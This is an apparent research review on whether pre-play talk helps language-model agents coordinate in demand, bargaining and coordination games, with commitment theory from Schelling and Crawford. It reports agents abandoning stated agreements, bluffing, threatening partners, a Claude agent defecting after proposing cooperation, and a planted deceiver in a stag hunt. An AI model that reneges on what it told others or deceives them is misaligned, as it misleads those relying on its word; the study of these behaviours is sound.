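In another game, an agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner accepted and claimed exactly that. When submitting its own claim, the first agent recalculated its best plan and claimed 10 wood, two more than agreed. In its reasoning, it recalled that the partner had probably taken 5 to 8 stone, but left out the 2 wood. Yao and colleagues call cases like this "proposer amnesia" because the agent that proposed the division fails to follow it. They found expressions of agreement in the last few messages of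 52.3 percent of the rounds that ended in a clash. They used automatic text matching, which can count a phrase such as "sounds good" even when the agents have not settled on any numbers.

Language models also read all 720 games and labeled what went wrong. They labeled a round "agreement abandonment" if an agent publicly stated a specific plan and then made a different claim without warning. The partner didn't have to accept the plan, so the label covers any failure to follow through on a stated plan, including broken agreements. "Coordination withdrawal" means an agent retreated to a low-value claim because reaching a better agreement seemed risky. "Misaligned mental models" means the agents disagreed about the rules or the projects and never resolved the disagreement.

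| Rounds | Agreement abandonment | Coordination withdrawal | Misaligned mental models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 17.1% | 32.6% | 21.4% |
| Best total reached | 7.4% | 11.9% | 17.1% |
| Claims fit but fell short | 20.8% | 66.4% | 19.8% |
| Clash | 41.7% | 32.8% | 38.8% |

A round can have several labels. The table implies that agents abandoned a stated plan in about 490 of the 2,880 rounds and that about 190 of these ended in a clash. Clashes occurred in about 38 percent of the rounds where an agent abandoned its plan and 11 percent of the rest. Many abandoned plans did not lead to a clash, presumably because the claims left some of the resource unused or the agent switched to something its partner didn't want.

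These labels are useful evidence, but they probably overstate how much broken agreements explain. The judging models saw whether each round ended in a clash, which may have made them more likely to find a broken promise. Yao and colleagues checked the labels against human annotations on 40 rounds. For agreement abandonment, the model's labels matched the human's with a score of 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is a decent match, but the sample is small, and only about 8 of the rounds contained an abandoned plan according to the human annotations.

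Not all of the cases look like forgetting. In one example, an agent told its partner that it was leaning toward fiber, then bought mostly silicon and caused a clash. In its private reasoning, the agent accused the partner of lying about its plans in an earlier round and concluded that the partner couldn't be trusted. This looks more like distrust or retaliation, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated failures of coordination from deliberate defection. Their instructions may also have encouraged some deception, since the sample reply given to the agents includes the private thought "They might want gold. I should bluff."

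Some of the misunderstandings may likewise come from the setup. Both agents had projects called project_a, project_b and project_c, but the names referred to different projects for each agent. In one game, the agents argued over what project_c required, each treating its own version as correct, although the instructions stated that the other party had different projects. People playing with named goods would be less likely to make this mistake.

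Coding agents in *CooperBench* (2026) also told each other their plans but struggled to keep to them. Yao and colleagues suggest making agents repeat the agreed division in their final claim, or adding a short check between the conversation and the claim. Either could prevent many clashes if the agents are forgetting what they agreed, but would do less against an agent that has decided to take more than it promised.

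### First proposals, repeated claims and equal splits

In most of the rounds that fell short of the best total, the agents' claims were compatible, but different claims would have earned them more.

One possible cause is that agents accepted early proposals too readily. In 12.9 percent of rounds, an agent proposed what its partner should take, such as 4 stone. These proposals usually came in the first message, before either agent had learned anything about the other's projects. In the first round of games with fixed projects, partners followed 20.4 percent of them exactly. Yao and colleagues consider this harmful because 8.2 percent of these proposals were followed but fell short of the best total, while 12.2 percent were followed and reached it.

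Accepting an early proposal was not obviously worse than whatever else agents were doing. About 60 percent of the first-round proposals that partners followed led to the best total, compared with about 52 percent of all rounds, as implied by the label table. In games where the projects changed every round, however, only about 41 percent of followed proposals led to the best total. Accepting an early proposal may be a reasonable way to choose among several good plans but a poor way to find the best one when needs have just changed.

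Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44 percent of proposals, Qwen 3.5 Flash 32 percent and GPT-5 Mini 21 percent. GPT-5 Mini also used threatening language most often. In one published example, an agent got its partner to promise to claim only 4 units of a resource by offering to claim 6 itself and threatening to take all 10 otherwise. Yao and colleagues' keyword search found threats in 14 percent of GPT-5 Mini's talking turns, but the judging models, which did not count neutral warnings about clashes, found threats in only 2.4 percent of rounds overall. Appeals to fairness show a similar gap, so the keyword counts are better for comparing models than for estimating how often they bargained hard.

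#### Repeating a poor division

After their claims clashed, agents made the same claims again only 0.6 percent of the time. When their claims were compatible but fell short of the best total, they repeated them 29.2 percent of the time. Repetition was more common when both agents remembered the earlier rounds (40.7 percent) than when one didn't (15.9 percent), which suggests that a shared history can help keep agents in a poor division as well as a good one.

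Yao and colleagues call this "stubborn anchoring", but it can be sensible when goals conflict. Suppose the agents in the 10-stone scenario have settled on 6 and 4, which earns them 27 of the possible 29 points. If they reopen the question, they might reach 29 or they might clash and earn nothing. Reopening it raises their expected total only if the chance of a clash is below 2 in 29, or about 7 percent. Agents in the main experiment clashed in 15.7 percent of rounds. The agent that would drop to 2 points under the 29-point split has a further reason to keep the current one.

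That defense is weaker when goals are compatible, because a better plan would then make at least one agent better off without hurting the other. Yet agents repeated poor claims more often in those games (46.0 percent) than in high-conflict games (28.3 percent). Qwen 3.5 Flash was the clearest case. In games with compatible goals, pairs of Qwen agents repeated 31 of 51 poor divisions when both kept their memory, but 5 of 24 when one lost it. Starting the conversation afresh seems to have helped them find better divisions.

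Taking turns could have solved the problem at high conflict. Two agents who alternated between 27 and 2 points in the 10-stone scenario would each earn 58 points over four rounds, while splitting the stones 5–5 every round would earn them 36 and 52. But when projects stayed the same, the higher earner changed from one round to the next only 16.3 percent of the time, and pairs alternated through all four rounds in only 2.2 percent of games. The human participants who used rock-paper-scissors to choose between unequal contracts found a fair way to reach an efficient outcome, which the agents seldom did in their four rounds.

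#### Equal splits

The two agents claimed equal amounts of a shared resource in 12.5 percent of rounds. Yao and colleagues see this partly as a shortcut that lets agents avoid finding out what their partner needs. In the 10-stone scenario, a 5–5 split leaves Agent 1 with 2 stone it can't use. In one published game, an agent could have earned 18 points from 6 stone but accepted 5 after its partner suggested a middle ground.

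Nearly half of the equal splits fell short of the best total, but so did nearly half of all rounds. An equal split also protects against a clash over the resource being split, so an agent that can't verify its partner's needs may reasonably settle for one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appealed to fairness most often, also split equally most often, in 15.9 percent of rounds, compared with 10.7 percent for GPT-5 Mini.

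### Showing the agents each other's projects

Agents with hidden projects might fail simply because they don't know what their partner needs. To test this, Yao and colleagues ran 120 more games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini in which each agent could read both sets of projects before talking. They compared the results with the same pairing's games with hidden projects.

| | Projects hidden | Projects shown |
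|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a clash | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with an equal split that fell short | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Poor divisions repeated in the next round | 23.1% | 46.7% |

Showing the projects helped somewhat, reducing clashes from about 59 to 39 rounds out of 480. Clashes fell most at high conflict when both agents kept their memory, from 9 rounds in 80 to 3. But the share of rounds that reached the best total also fell, by about 3 percentage points. Wasteful equal splits became rare, which suggests that agents had often split equally because they didn't know that another division would be better.

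Repetition of poor divisions doubled when agents had full information about their partner's needs. Yao and colleagues conclude that the repetition comes from how agents settle on plans, not from uncertainty about those needs. Agents with full information agreed on a plan early and then didn't revisit it. The doubling probably rests on a few dozen rounds, though, because the main experiment had only 339 poor divisions across all six pairings. It could also have occurred because full information removed the most wasteful divisions. Those left over would be closer to the best total, so agents would have less to gain by changing them.

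The choice of pairing may also make the results look better than they are. Yao and colleagues picked Qwen 3.5 Flash with GPT-5 Mini because it was the least efficient mixed pairing at high conflict, and then used those same games as the baseline. A pairing chosen for its poor results tends to do a little better the next time, even if nothing has changed.

Two smaller tests, each with 20 high-conflict games, paired Qwen 3.5 Flash with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling the agents to start by describing their projects cut clashes from 28.7 to 17.5 percent of rounds and raised the share of rounds that reached the best total from 20.7 to 28.8 percent. Telling them to reason about their partner's goals lowered that share to 16.3 percent. Yao and colleagues suspect that the second instruction distracted agents from carrying out their own plans.

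### How much this reveals about the demand game

Talk in the resource game can reveal what each agent needs as well as help the agents settle on a division. Agents volunteered details of their projects in more than half of the rounds, according to the judging models. The fall in clashes from 78 to 30 percent at high conflict therefore combines both effects. Talk might reduce clashes less in a demand game with known payoffs, where it can only help the players settle on a division.

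The test with visible projects doesn't show whether talk helps by sharing information or in the way it does in a demand game, because the agents could always talk. Telling these apart would require another baseline in which agents see both sets of projects but make their claims without messages. If those agents clashed about as rarely as agents who could also talk, most of the benefit would come from information. If they still clashed often, talk would be helping as it does in a demand game. Even with visible projects, agents who knew the supply and both sets of needs and could exchange five messages each made incompatible claims in 8 percent of rounds. At high conflict, when one agent lost its memory, the figure was 19 percent.

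The resource game also gives agents more chances to fail than the demand game does, because they can clash over any of three resources instead of one sum. But they play four rounds together, so an agent has some reason to keep its word, and an agreement that leaves resources unused can survive a small departure. Agents have no outside options, so they can't do better by walking away. Yao and colleagues focused on what the pair earned together, so their results provide little evidence about who would win the larger share of a fixed sum.

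### Models that remain untested

The three main models were fairly small or already several months old when the experiment appeared in May 2026. Yao and colleagues note that larger flagship models and pairs of a person and an agent remain untested. They also ran two other models against copies of themselves, with talk. When goals were compatible, Qwen 3.6 Plus reached the best total in 79.2 percent of rounds and MiniMax M2.7 in 35.8 percent, compared with an average of 70.2 percent for the three main models. A newer model is therefore not necessarily better at this game.

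Yao and colleagues' experiment predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, and the eight models that TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists from a single month: Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three versions of Gemini 4 (Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon), Qwen4-Max, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. These models might reason better about what their partner will claim, and lapses like those in the published examples, such as forgetting 2 units of wood, may become rarer. But better reasoning alone may not make agents keep their word. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), which tested more recent models than Yao and colleagues did, including GPT-5.5, in a different game, a Claude agent proposed that both sides cooperate and then defected while its partner cooperated.

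## Other games in which language-model agents exchange messages

No published experiment, with either 2026 or older models, seems to have let language-model agents talk before a one-shot Nash demand game and compared their claims with a no-talk baseline. The closest substitute is the shared-pool game, in which talk sharply reduced clashes. Other experiments cover parts of the problem: the demand game without messages, Battle of the Sexes with and without messages, a version of Chicken, and contract negotiation.

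### The demand game without talk

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, 25 models from seven developers played 38 games, including the demand game over 100 tokens. Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41 percent on average, and OpenAI's newest models asked for more. When different models played each other, average demands ranged from 32 to 51 percent. Two players who each ask for 32 to 41 tokens leave 18 to 36 unclaimed. Most people in identical positions split a fixed sum equally, so the models probably lost more by asking for too little than people would.

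Averages do not show how often claims clashed. Two players who each ask for 30 tokens half the time and 60 the other half ask for 45 on average, but they clash in a quarter of their games. The agents also played repeated games, most of them ten rounds long, and saw the full history, so this is not a one-shot test.

The study's conclusion that cooperative models do not demand less in bargaining is weaker than it looks. The strongest Anthropic models cooperated about 70 percent of the time in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, but they played only against programmed strategies, and played each game only once against each strategy. The comparison between models rests on 16 mostly cheaper ones, the most cooperative of which cooperated 57 percent of the time.

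Another game in the set is nearly a demand game. Each player harvests up to 50 units from a shared resource, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 70. The published cooperation rates combine this game with nine others, so they don't show how often players overharvested.

### Battle of the Sexes

*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether messages help two agents who want to match but prefer different options. Matching gave one agent a payoff of 10 and the other 7, and a mismatch gave both nothing. Two players who randomized as in Farrell's baseline would each choose their favorite with probability 10/17 and match in 48 percent of games.

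Each agent ran on GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick and played against a copy of itself in English, Arabic or Vietnamese. The experimenters told each agent to be cooperative or selfish, and each pair played one round or ten. In half the games, each agent wrote one message before each choice.

Messages brought little gain and sometimes a decline:

- **Llama 4 Maverick** earned as much or more with messages in Vietnamese. In English and Arabic it often did slightly better without them, especially in one-shot games. Over ten rounds, averaged across languages, its coordination improved modestly without messages and fell slightly with them.
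- **GPT-4o** agents without messages mismatched almost every time at first and reached moderate coordination by the tenth round. With messages they improved only slightly and finished lower.

GPT-4o's poor start without messages would be expected if both copies usually chose their own favorite. If each insists 95 percent of the time, they match in fewer than 10 percent of games. One message from each side should have been able to fix this, and it is unclear why it didn't. Average message length in one-shot games ranged from about 200 to 420 characters, which is ample for a proposal. Perhaps both agents argued for their favorites, as people do in two-way talk, or both cooperatively offered to give way. Either would leave them mismatched.

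The experiment gives stronger evidence that messages did not help much than that they did harm. The published totals work out to only 60 one-shot games for each combination of model, language and treatment. With samples that small, two coordination rates near 50 percent must differ by about 18 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals are wide and call for more work on the differences between languages.

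Those differences don't follow a simple rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages helped Llama in Arabic and in most of the English settings but hurt it in Vietnamese. This is roughly the reverse of what happened in Battle of the Sexes. GPT-4o did slightly worse with messages in all three languages. Native speakers had checked the translated prompts, so crude translation errors are an unlikely cause.

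### Steadier play in Snowdrift

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* reports the largest experiment to compare play with and without messages. Four small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, played 19,200 ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, Snowdrift (another name for Chicken) and Harmony, in which one option pays more whatever the other agent does. In half of the games, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every choice. The experimenters measured how often agents switched options from one round to the next, not how well they coordinated.

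Agents changed their play from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. Across 96 combinations of model, game and background story, messages made play steadier in 71, made it less steady in five and had no clear effect in 20.

Agents can play consistently and still make incompatible choices. In this version of Snowdrift, a bold agent facing a cautious one gets 5 points, and the cautious one gets 1. Two cautious agents get 3 each, and two bold agents get nothing. The table shows what different patterns of play would earn over ten rounds.

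| Pattern of play | How often agents switch | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cautious | 0% | 3 each |
| One always bold, one always cautious | 0% | 5 and 1 |
| Both always bold | 0% | 0 each |
| Taking turns at being bold | 100% | 3 each |
| Both switching together | 100% | 1.5 each |

To learn whether talk prevented clashes, one has to look at the joint outcomes, not at how steady each agent's choices are. Two agents that always repeat their choices can clash in every round, while two that take turns switch every round and never clash.

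#### Snowdrift as a demand game

These payoffs are the same as in a demand game over 6 points with two possible claims, 1 and 5, under the "split the difference" rule. Claims of 1 and 5 divide the sum exactly. Two claims of 1 leave 4 points to share, so each player gets 3. Two claims of 5 clash. Rounds in which both agents were bold are therefore clashes, and their share fell from 25 to 6 percent with messages. The next table gives each model's clash rate, calculated from its average payoffs.

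| Model | Switching: no talk | Switching: talk | Clashes: no talk | Clashes: talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.5% | 12.6% | 43.5% | 2.8% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 98.5% | 19.1% | 38.6% | 9.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.8% | 25.8% | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 42.5% | 30.3% | 6.5% | 4.5% |

Qwen and Granite account for more than 90 percent of the fall in clashes. Without messages, they switched between the two options almost every round. In 583 of 600 Snowdrift games, both Qwen agents switched every round, and in 88 percent of those games they chose the same option each time, so they clashed every second round.

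This alternation looks more like a quirk than a strategy, because the same models also alternated in Harmony, where switching away from the better option only loses points. The models may tend to avoid repeating the letter they have just written. The experimenters suggest this explanation but did not test it, and they always labeled the options A and B in the same order. If this explanation is right, messages prevented clashes mainly by breaking a habit that could not appear in a one-shot game.

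The sharing rule also makes the result look better. With messages, both agents were cautious in 75 percent of Snowdrift rounds, up from 48 percent, while rounds with one bold and one cautious agent fell from 27 to 18 percent. If the agents had made the same choices under "take what you bid", two cautious claims would have wasted 4 of the 6 points, and efficiency would have been about 43 percent both with and without messages. Agents might well have chosen differently under that rule, but the calculation shows that a large fall in clashes can come entirely from caution.

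The agents also could not use the messages as Farrell's speakers do, because their instructions told them not to reveal which option they would choose. They could express goodwill or ambition, but they could not announce "I will be bold."

#### Action uncertainty and drift

The experimenters separated two reasons why an agent might switch. Let p be the probability that it chooses A in one round and q the probability that it does so in the next. If the two choices are independent draws, they differ with probability

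p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = (q − p)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is drift, the change in the agent's leaning from one round to the next. The other two terms are action uncertainty, the randomness within each round. Unlike strategic uncertainty, action uncertainty concerns the agent's own choice. An agent that chooses A with probability 0.9 in both rounds switches 18 percent of the time from action uncertainty alone. If its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, it switches 82 percent of the time, and drift accounts for 64 of those 82 percentage points.

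The experimenters measured uncertainty and drift by replaying recorded games, changing only the latest message, and noting the probabilities the model gave to A and B. For Qwen, a real message from the partner lowered expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Lower uncertainty accounted for 8.7 points of that drop and less drift for 4.2.

Much of the effect did not depend on what the partner wrote. A few irrelevant sentences, beginning "The sky is blue", lowered Qwen's expected switching by 7.4 points, almost entirely by reducing uncertainty. When the experimenters presented the same sentences as the partner's message, expected switching rose by 8.2 points. For Falcon, irrelevant text worked about as well as a real message.

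The latest message had almost no immediate effect on Gemma or Granite. Yet Granite's switching fell by 73.5 points across the full games, so most of that drop must have come from something else, such as the accumulated history of messages and choices.

Models also interpreted messages based on the partner's last choice. For Gemma, a message about maximizing one's own score, compared with one about mutual benefit, raised expected switching by 12 points if the partner had last chosen A and lowered it by 24 points if the partner had last chosen B.

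#### The five reversals

All five cases in which messages made play less steady involved Falcon or Gemma, in stories about friends or colleagues:

| Model | Game | Partner described as |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | Snowdrift | Close friend |
| Falcon | Harmony | Close friend |
| Gemma | Stag hunt | Close friend |
| Gemma | Harmony | Close friend |
| Gemma | Stag hunt | Colleague |

These two models switched far less than the others to begin with, so there was less for messages to improve. The cause of the reversals is unknown. Qwen and Granite became steadier in every story, including the ones about friends.

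### Haggling with and without words

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a buyer agent and a seller agent bargained over a supply contract by taking turns making offers, each naming a quantity and a payment. The buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. The first accepted offer became the contract, and a pair that had not agreed after ten rounds got nothing.

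Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 2,160 negotiations in which they could write messages alongside their offers, and another 2,160 in which they could only send numbers and accept or reject. In this table, efficiency is the share of the available profit that the pair captured, before counting the cost of delay.

| | Offers with messages | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 98.9% | 96.4% |
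| Average rounds | 2.98 | 3.15 |
| Efficiency, all models | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Efficiency, strongest models | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Efficiency, weakest models | 91.0% | 87.7% |

Verbal messages helped a little, and mostly the weaker models. Without them, the share of negotiations that ended with no deal rose from 1.1 to 3.6 percent, a large relative increase that made little difference in money.

Removing words here is much less drastic than silencing players in a demand game, because the agents could still exchange about three offers, and each rejected offer gave the other side some information. Acceptance also fixed both sides' terms, so the agents could not agree on a division and then make incompatible claims. In the shared-pool game, by contrast, agents often abandoned a stated plan when they submitted their claims.

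For some models, letting agents exchange words changed how the buyer and seller split the profit, but the direction varied. In negotiations between two GPT-5-mini agents, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent when the agents could send only numbers. Removing words favored sellers for Google's two stronger models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and all three Qwen models showed no detectable shift. A firm that let its agent chat could therefore gain or lose, depending on the model and on whether the firm was buying or selling.

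### Agents that signal one thing and do another

Messages are less useful if some agents don't act on their own. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, put four agents in a stag hunt where each broadcast one word before choosing. If all four hunted stag, each got 10. An agent that hunted hare got 3 regardless, and an agent that hunted stag while any other hunted hare got nothing. The same four agents played five rounds and saw the full history.

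In some games, the experimenters made one agent always broadcast "stag" and always hunt hare. The share of the other agents hunting stag then fell from 98 percent in the first round to 43 percent in the second and 38 percent in the last. In games without a deceiver, 85 percent still hunted stag in the last round. When the deceiver hunted what it had broadcast half the time, cooperation fell more slowly, to 48 percent in the last round.

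After the first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek agents switched to hare and stayed there, which averages about 2.4 points a round over five rounds. Qwen and Llama agents usually went back to hunting stag, although the group could no longer succeed, and earned 0.45. In two-player games against the deceiver, Mixtral switched for good in all 9 of its games, while Qwen did so in none of its 11.

GPT-4o switched permanently in all 27 four-player games against a deceiver, but in only 10 of 27 games with five or six players. El Mir and colleagues classify models as prone to defect or persistent in cooperating, but GPT-4o's behavior suggests that these types are less fixed than the labels make them sound.

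The deceiver gained nothing from being believed, since hare yields 3 whatever the others do. In a one-shot demand game, a player who announces 50 and then claims 60 would lose by being believed, because the claims would clash. In repeated play, however, lying can benefit the liar, because a partner who protects itself by lowering its claim to 40 lets the liar collect 60 from then on. In the stag hunt, an agent could protect itself without rewarding the deceiver.

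### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single feature explains why messages helped in one and not in another.

| Game | Messages | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | Free text, one per agent each round | 1 or 10 | Little gain or a decline |
| Snowdrift | One short sentence, no announced moves | 10 | Clashes fell from 25% to 6% |
| Supply contract | Free text alongside offers | Up to 10 | Failures to agree fell from 3.6% to 1.1% |
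| Stag hunt, four players | One word | 5 | High cooperation until an agent deceived the others |

In the stag hunt, all the agents want the same outcome, and one word is enough to identify it. El Mir and colleagues built on an earlier experiment in which a one-word broadcast raised cooperation from zero to 96.7 percent. In Battle of the Sexes, two agents can each send a clear message and still disagree. A demand game that allows an equal split should resemble the stag hunt if both agents think of that split, and Battle of the Sexes if one has an outside option and expects more than half.

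GPT-4o learned to coordinate better over ten rounds without messages, so messages were not its only way to improve. Agents in a one-shot game have no history to learn from, which could make talk more valuable, but they also cannot fall into the alternating pattern that made Qwen and Granite clash so often without messages. The effect of talk in the first round would be a better guide to the one-shot game than the average effect over ten rounds.

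An agent in a demand game needs to be able to name a number in its messages. The Snowdrift experiment ruled this out by banning agents from announcing their moves. Free-text messages in Battle of the Sexes allowed it but brought little gain. The order of messages may matter more than their length, because the agent that writes second can accept the first agent's proposal.

El Mir and colleagues also tested whether hiding some messages would undermine cooperation. When they told agents that each could see only its neighbors' messages, groups achieved a full stag hunt in 5 percent of rounds. When they hid the same messages without telling the agents, groups achieved one in every round. The prompt in the second case also left out the number of players, so the disclosure may not explain the whole difference. The wording of the prompt mattered even when all messages were visible. Groups then succeeded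 in 70 percent of rounds under the more detailed prompt and 100 percent under the less detailed one, a gap larger than many of the reported effects of talk.

Strategic behavior can change quickly between model generations. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports a cooperation rate of 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini and 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Coordination was more stable, with all 25 models scoring between 62 and 85 percent in a group of games that included Battle of the Sexes. This is some reason to think that results from coordination games will hold for newer models longer than results from social dilemmas, but the agents sent no messages in these games.

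### What experimenters have not tested

The missing experiment is the demand game itself, with one group of agents making claims without communicating and another exchanging messages first. Both agents should know the rules and payoffs, so that messages cannot help by revealing what each one needs. Experimenters could also measure directly whether agents follow through by comparing each announced number with the eventual claim, whereas in the shared-pool study language models had to infer broken plans from transcripts.

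None of these experiments compares one-way with two-way talk either. This gap is serious because people coordinated far better in Battle of the Sexes when only one player could speak. If language-model agents behaved similarly, the weak results of Buscemi and colleagues would be due to who could speak rather than to any failure to communicate. An experimenter could test this by letting only one agent send messages and leaving everything else unchanged.

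These games also lacked outside options. In the supply-chain experiment, both sides got nothing if they failed to agree, and agents in the other games had to choose one of two moves. It is therefore unknown whether a language-model agent with a safe alternative would use talk to ask for more, opt out less often because of the talk, or claim less than it had agreed to. Repeating Feltovich and Swierzbinski's comparison of silence, chat and binding contracts, this time with language-model agents, would answer most of these questions.

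The strongest models of 2026 are largely untested in these games. The Battle of the Sexes experiment used models from 2024 and 2025, and the Snowdrift experiment used small ones that do not reason at length before choosing. The supply-chain study included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but in a game with binding agreements. Pairs of one person and one agent have played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, but apparently not the demand game.

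These tests would need many more games than Buscemi and colleagues ran in each setting. An experimenter would need about 800 one-shot games per treatment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in coordination from 48 to 55 percent, the gain people got from one two-way exchange. Detecting a fall in clashes from 11 to 5 percent would take about 320 games per treatment. Each game requires only a few short replies, so the cost should be modest even with several models and prompts.

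## Announcements that commit the speaker to a demand

A player who announces "60" in cheap talk can still claim 50, and the listener knows it. If the speaker would lose something by claiming less than 60, the listener has a better reason to believe the announcement and ask for only 40. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) builds a theory of bargaining power on this idea. It considers situations where more for one side means less for the other, but any division within some range is better for both than no deal. Each side would therefore retreat if it had to, and each knows this about the other. A bargainer who visibly and irreversibly gives up the freedom to retreat leaves the other side to choose between accepting the demand and getting nothing.

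### How a statement becomes binding

Schelling's example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer can say that $16,000 is the limit, but the seller knows it isn't. So the buyer makes it true by agreeing to forfeit $5,000 to a third party if the price goes above $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now leave the buyer $2,000 worse off than walking away, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house.

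The same arithmetic gives the penalty needed in a demand game over 100. Suppose a player announces 60 and must pay a penalty of 15 for claiming less. If the other player is going to ask for 50, the speaker gets nothing by claiming 60 and 35 by backing down to 50, so the announcement doesn't bind. A penalty of 15 rules out only the divisions that give the speaker less than 15. To rule out every division that gives the speaker less than 60, the penalty has to be at least 60, the full amount of the demand. In the house example, the buyer stood to gain $4,000 at the announced price, so any forfeit above $4,000 would have been enough.

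Few bargainers can arrange a bet like this, but many can stake their reputation. Schelling describes union leaders who stir up their members so much before wage talks that the leaders would lose their jobs if they settled for less. National representatives make public statements that leave voters unwilling to accept any concession. Such a statement works only if the audience sees both the opening demand and the final terms, so a negotiator whose opponent has an audience may insist on secrecy. Most laboratory players are anonymous and have no audience, so they risk little by announcing a demand except the discomfort of breaking their word. An early number that binds nobody can still influence the terms through anchoring.

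A commitment can also fail after a bargainer has made it. In the house example, the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. An opponent can also give the speaker an excuse to retreat by arguing that a concession is consistent with the original position. Schelling thought commitments held best when they rested on a principle or a round number, because it is hard to convince anyone that a bargainer's final offer is $2.07½ rather than $2.02¼.

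### The race to be firm

Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever says it first wins, because the other side can then only accept or refuse. But if they bargain by letter, and each letter binds its writer on signing, both may sign before either letter arrives, committing themselves to incompatible positions and losing the sale.

If two players simultaneously announce incompatible demands of 60 each before a demand game, they can still compromise when the announcements are non-binding, but a clash is certain when they are binding. Players who can commit therefore have reason to announce early and to avoid hearing the other's announcement. Schelling points out that a bargainer who cannot receive messages has an advantage, since news of the other side's commitment can't deter them. The other side, knowing this, may decide not to risk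 a stalemate.

Announcing a demand is also a gamble when nobody knows whether it will hold. The following example is an illustration with invented rules. Two players divide 100. Each either stays silent or announces a demand of d, where d is more than 50, and they make this choice at the same time. An announcement sticks with probability s, independently of the other player's. The outcome then depends on how many announcements stick:

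- If neither sticks, the players split the 100 evenly.
- If one sticks, that player gets d and the other gets 100 − d.
- If both stick, both players get nothing.

Against a silent partner, announcing yields d with probability s and 50 otherwise. Staying silent yields 50, so the expected gain from announcing is s(d − 50).

Against a partner who announces, a silent player gets 100 − d with probability s and 50 otherwise, which averages 50 − s(d − 50). If both announce, each player's average has three parts:

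- With probability s(1 − s), only the player's own announcement sticks, and they get d.
- With probability s(1 − s), only the partner's sticks, and they get 100 − d.
- With probability (1 − s)², neither sticks, and they get 50.

These add up to 100s(1 − s) + 50(1 − s)², or 50(1 − s²). Subtracting the payoff from staying silent gives a gain from announcing of s(d − 50) − 50s², or s(d − 50 − 50s).

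If s is below (d − 50)/50, this gain is positive whatever the partner does, so both players announce and the chance of an impasse is s². If s is above (d − 50)/50, announcing is better against a silent partner but worse against one who announces. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player announces with a probability a that makes the average gain zero. This requires d − 50 = 50sa, so a = (d − 50)/(50s). The probability that a player announces and the announcement sticks is then a × s = (d − 50)/50. In both cases, the chance of an impasse is the square of the smaller of s and (d − 50)/50.

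| Demand d | Chance that it sticks | How often each player announces | Impasse | Average payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1 | 100% | 1% | 49.5 |
| 60 | 0.7 | 29% | 4% | 48 |
| 90 | 0.3 | 100% | 9% | 45.5 |
| 90 | 0.7 | 100% | 49% | 25.5 |
| 90 | 1 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

With a demand of 60, the chance of an impasse never exceeds 4 percent, because players announce less often as announcements become more reliable. With a demand of 90, the prize is so large that both players always announce unless s is above 0.8.

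When d is 90 and s is 0.7, both players would be better off if nobody could announce anything, since each would get 50 instead of 25.5. But if only one player announces, that player averages 78 and the other averages 22, so neither can safely stay silent. Speaking in turn would not help here, because a player who hears the other announce 90 still gains 3.5 by announcing 90 in return. It would help with a demand of 60, where announcing in return loses 17.5. If only one player can ever announce, an impasse is impossible at any d, as with one-way cheap talk, but the speaker takes most of the gain.

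### Why rational players might still clash

In the example, the chance that an announcement sticks is fixed. In a 1982 model, Vincent Crawford instead let players decide whether to back down. Two players simultaneously choose demands, knowing how likely different costs of backing down are. If the demands are incompatible, each player privately learns their own cost, then decides whether to hold firm or accept what the other's demand leaves. If both hold firm, they reach an impasse.

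Suppose both players have demanded 70 out of 100. A player who backs down gets 30 minus the cost of retreating, so one whose cost is above 30 does better by holding firm whatever the other does. A player with a lower cost may retreat if they expect the other to hold firm. A larger demand can make the opponent less willing to retreat because it leaves them less. If one player had demanded only 55, the other would get 45 before the cost of retreating, and only a cost above 45 would rule out backing down.

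*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reports Crawford's result that if high costs of backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium involves some chance of disagreement. The same thing happens in the example. When s is low, announcing carries almost no risk, so both players do it and sometimes both get stuck. When s is high enough, there are also equilibria in which one player announces, the other stays silent and they avoid a clash, but the players would still need some way to settle who gets to announce.

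The outcome depends heavily on whether both sides know what each would lose by backing down. If they know this exactly and can choose whether to back down, theory typically predicts an agreement, and commitment affects only who gets what. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, draw this conclusion from several models, including two by Abhinay Muthoo from the 1990s.

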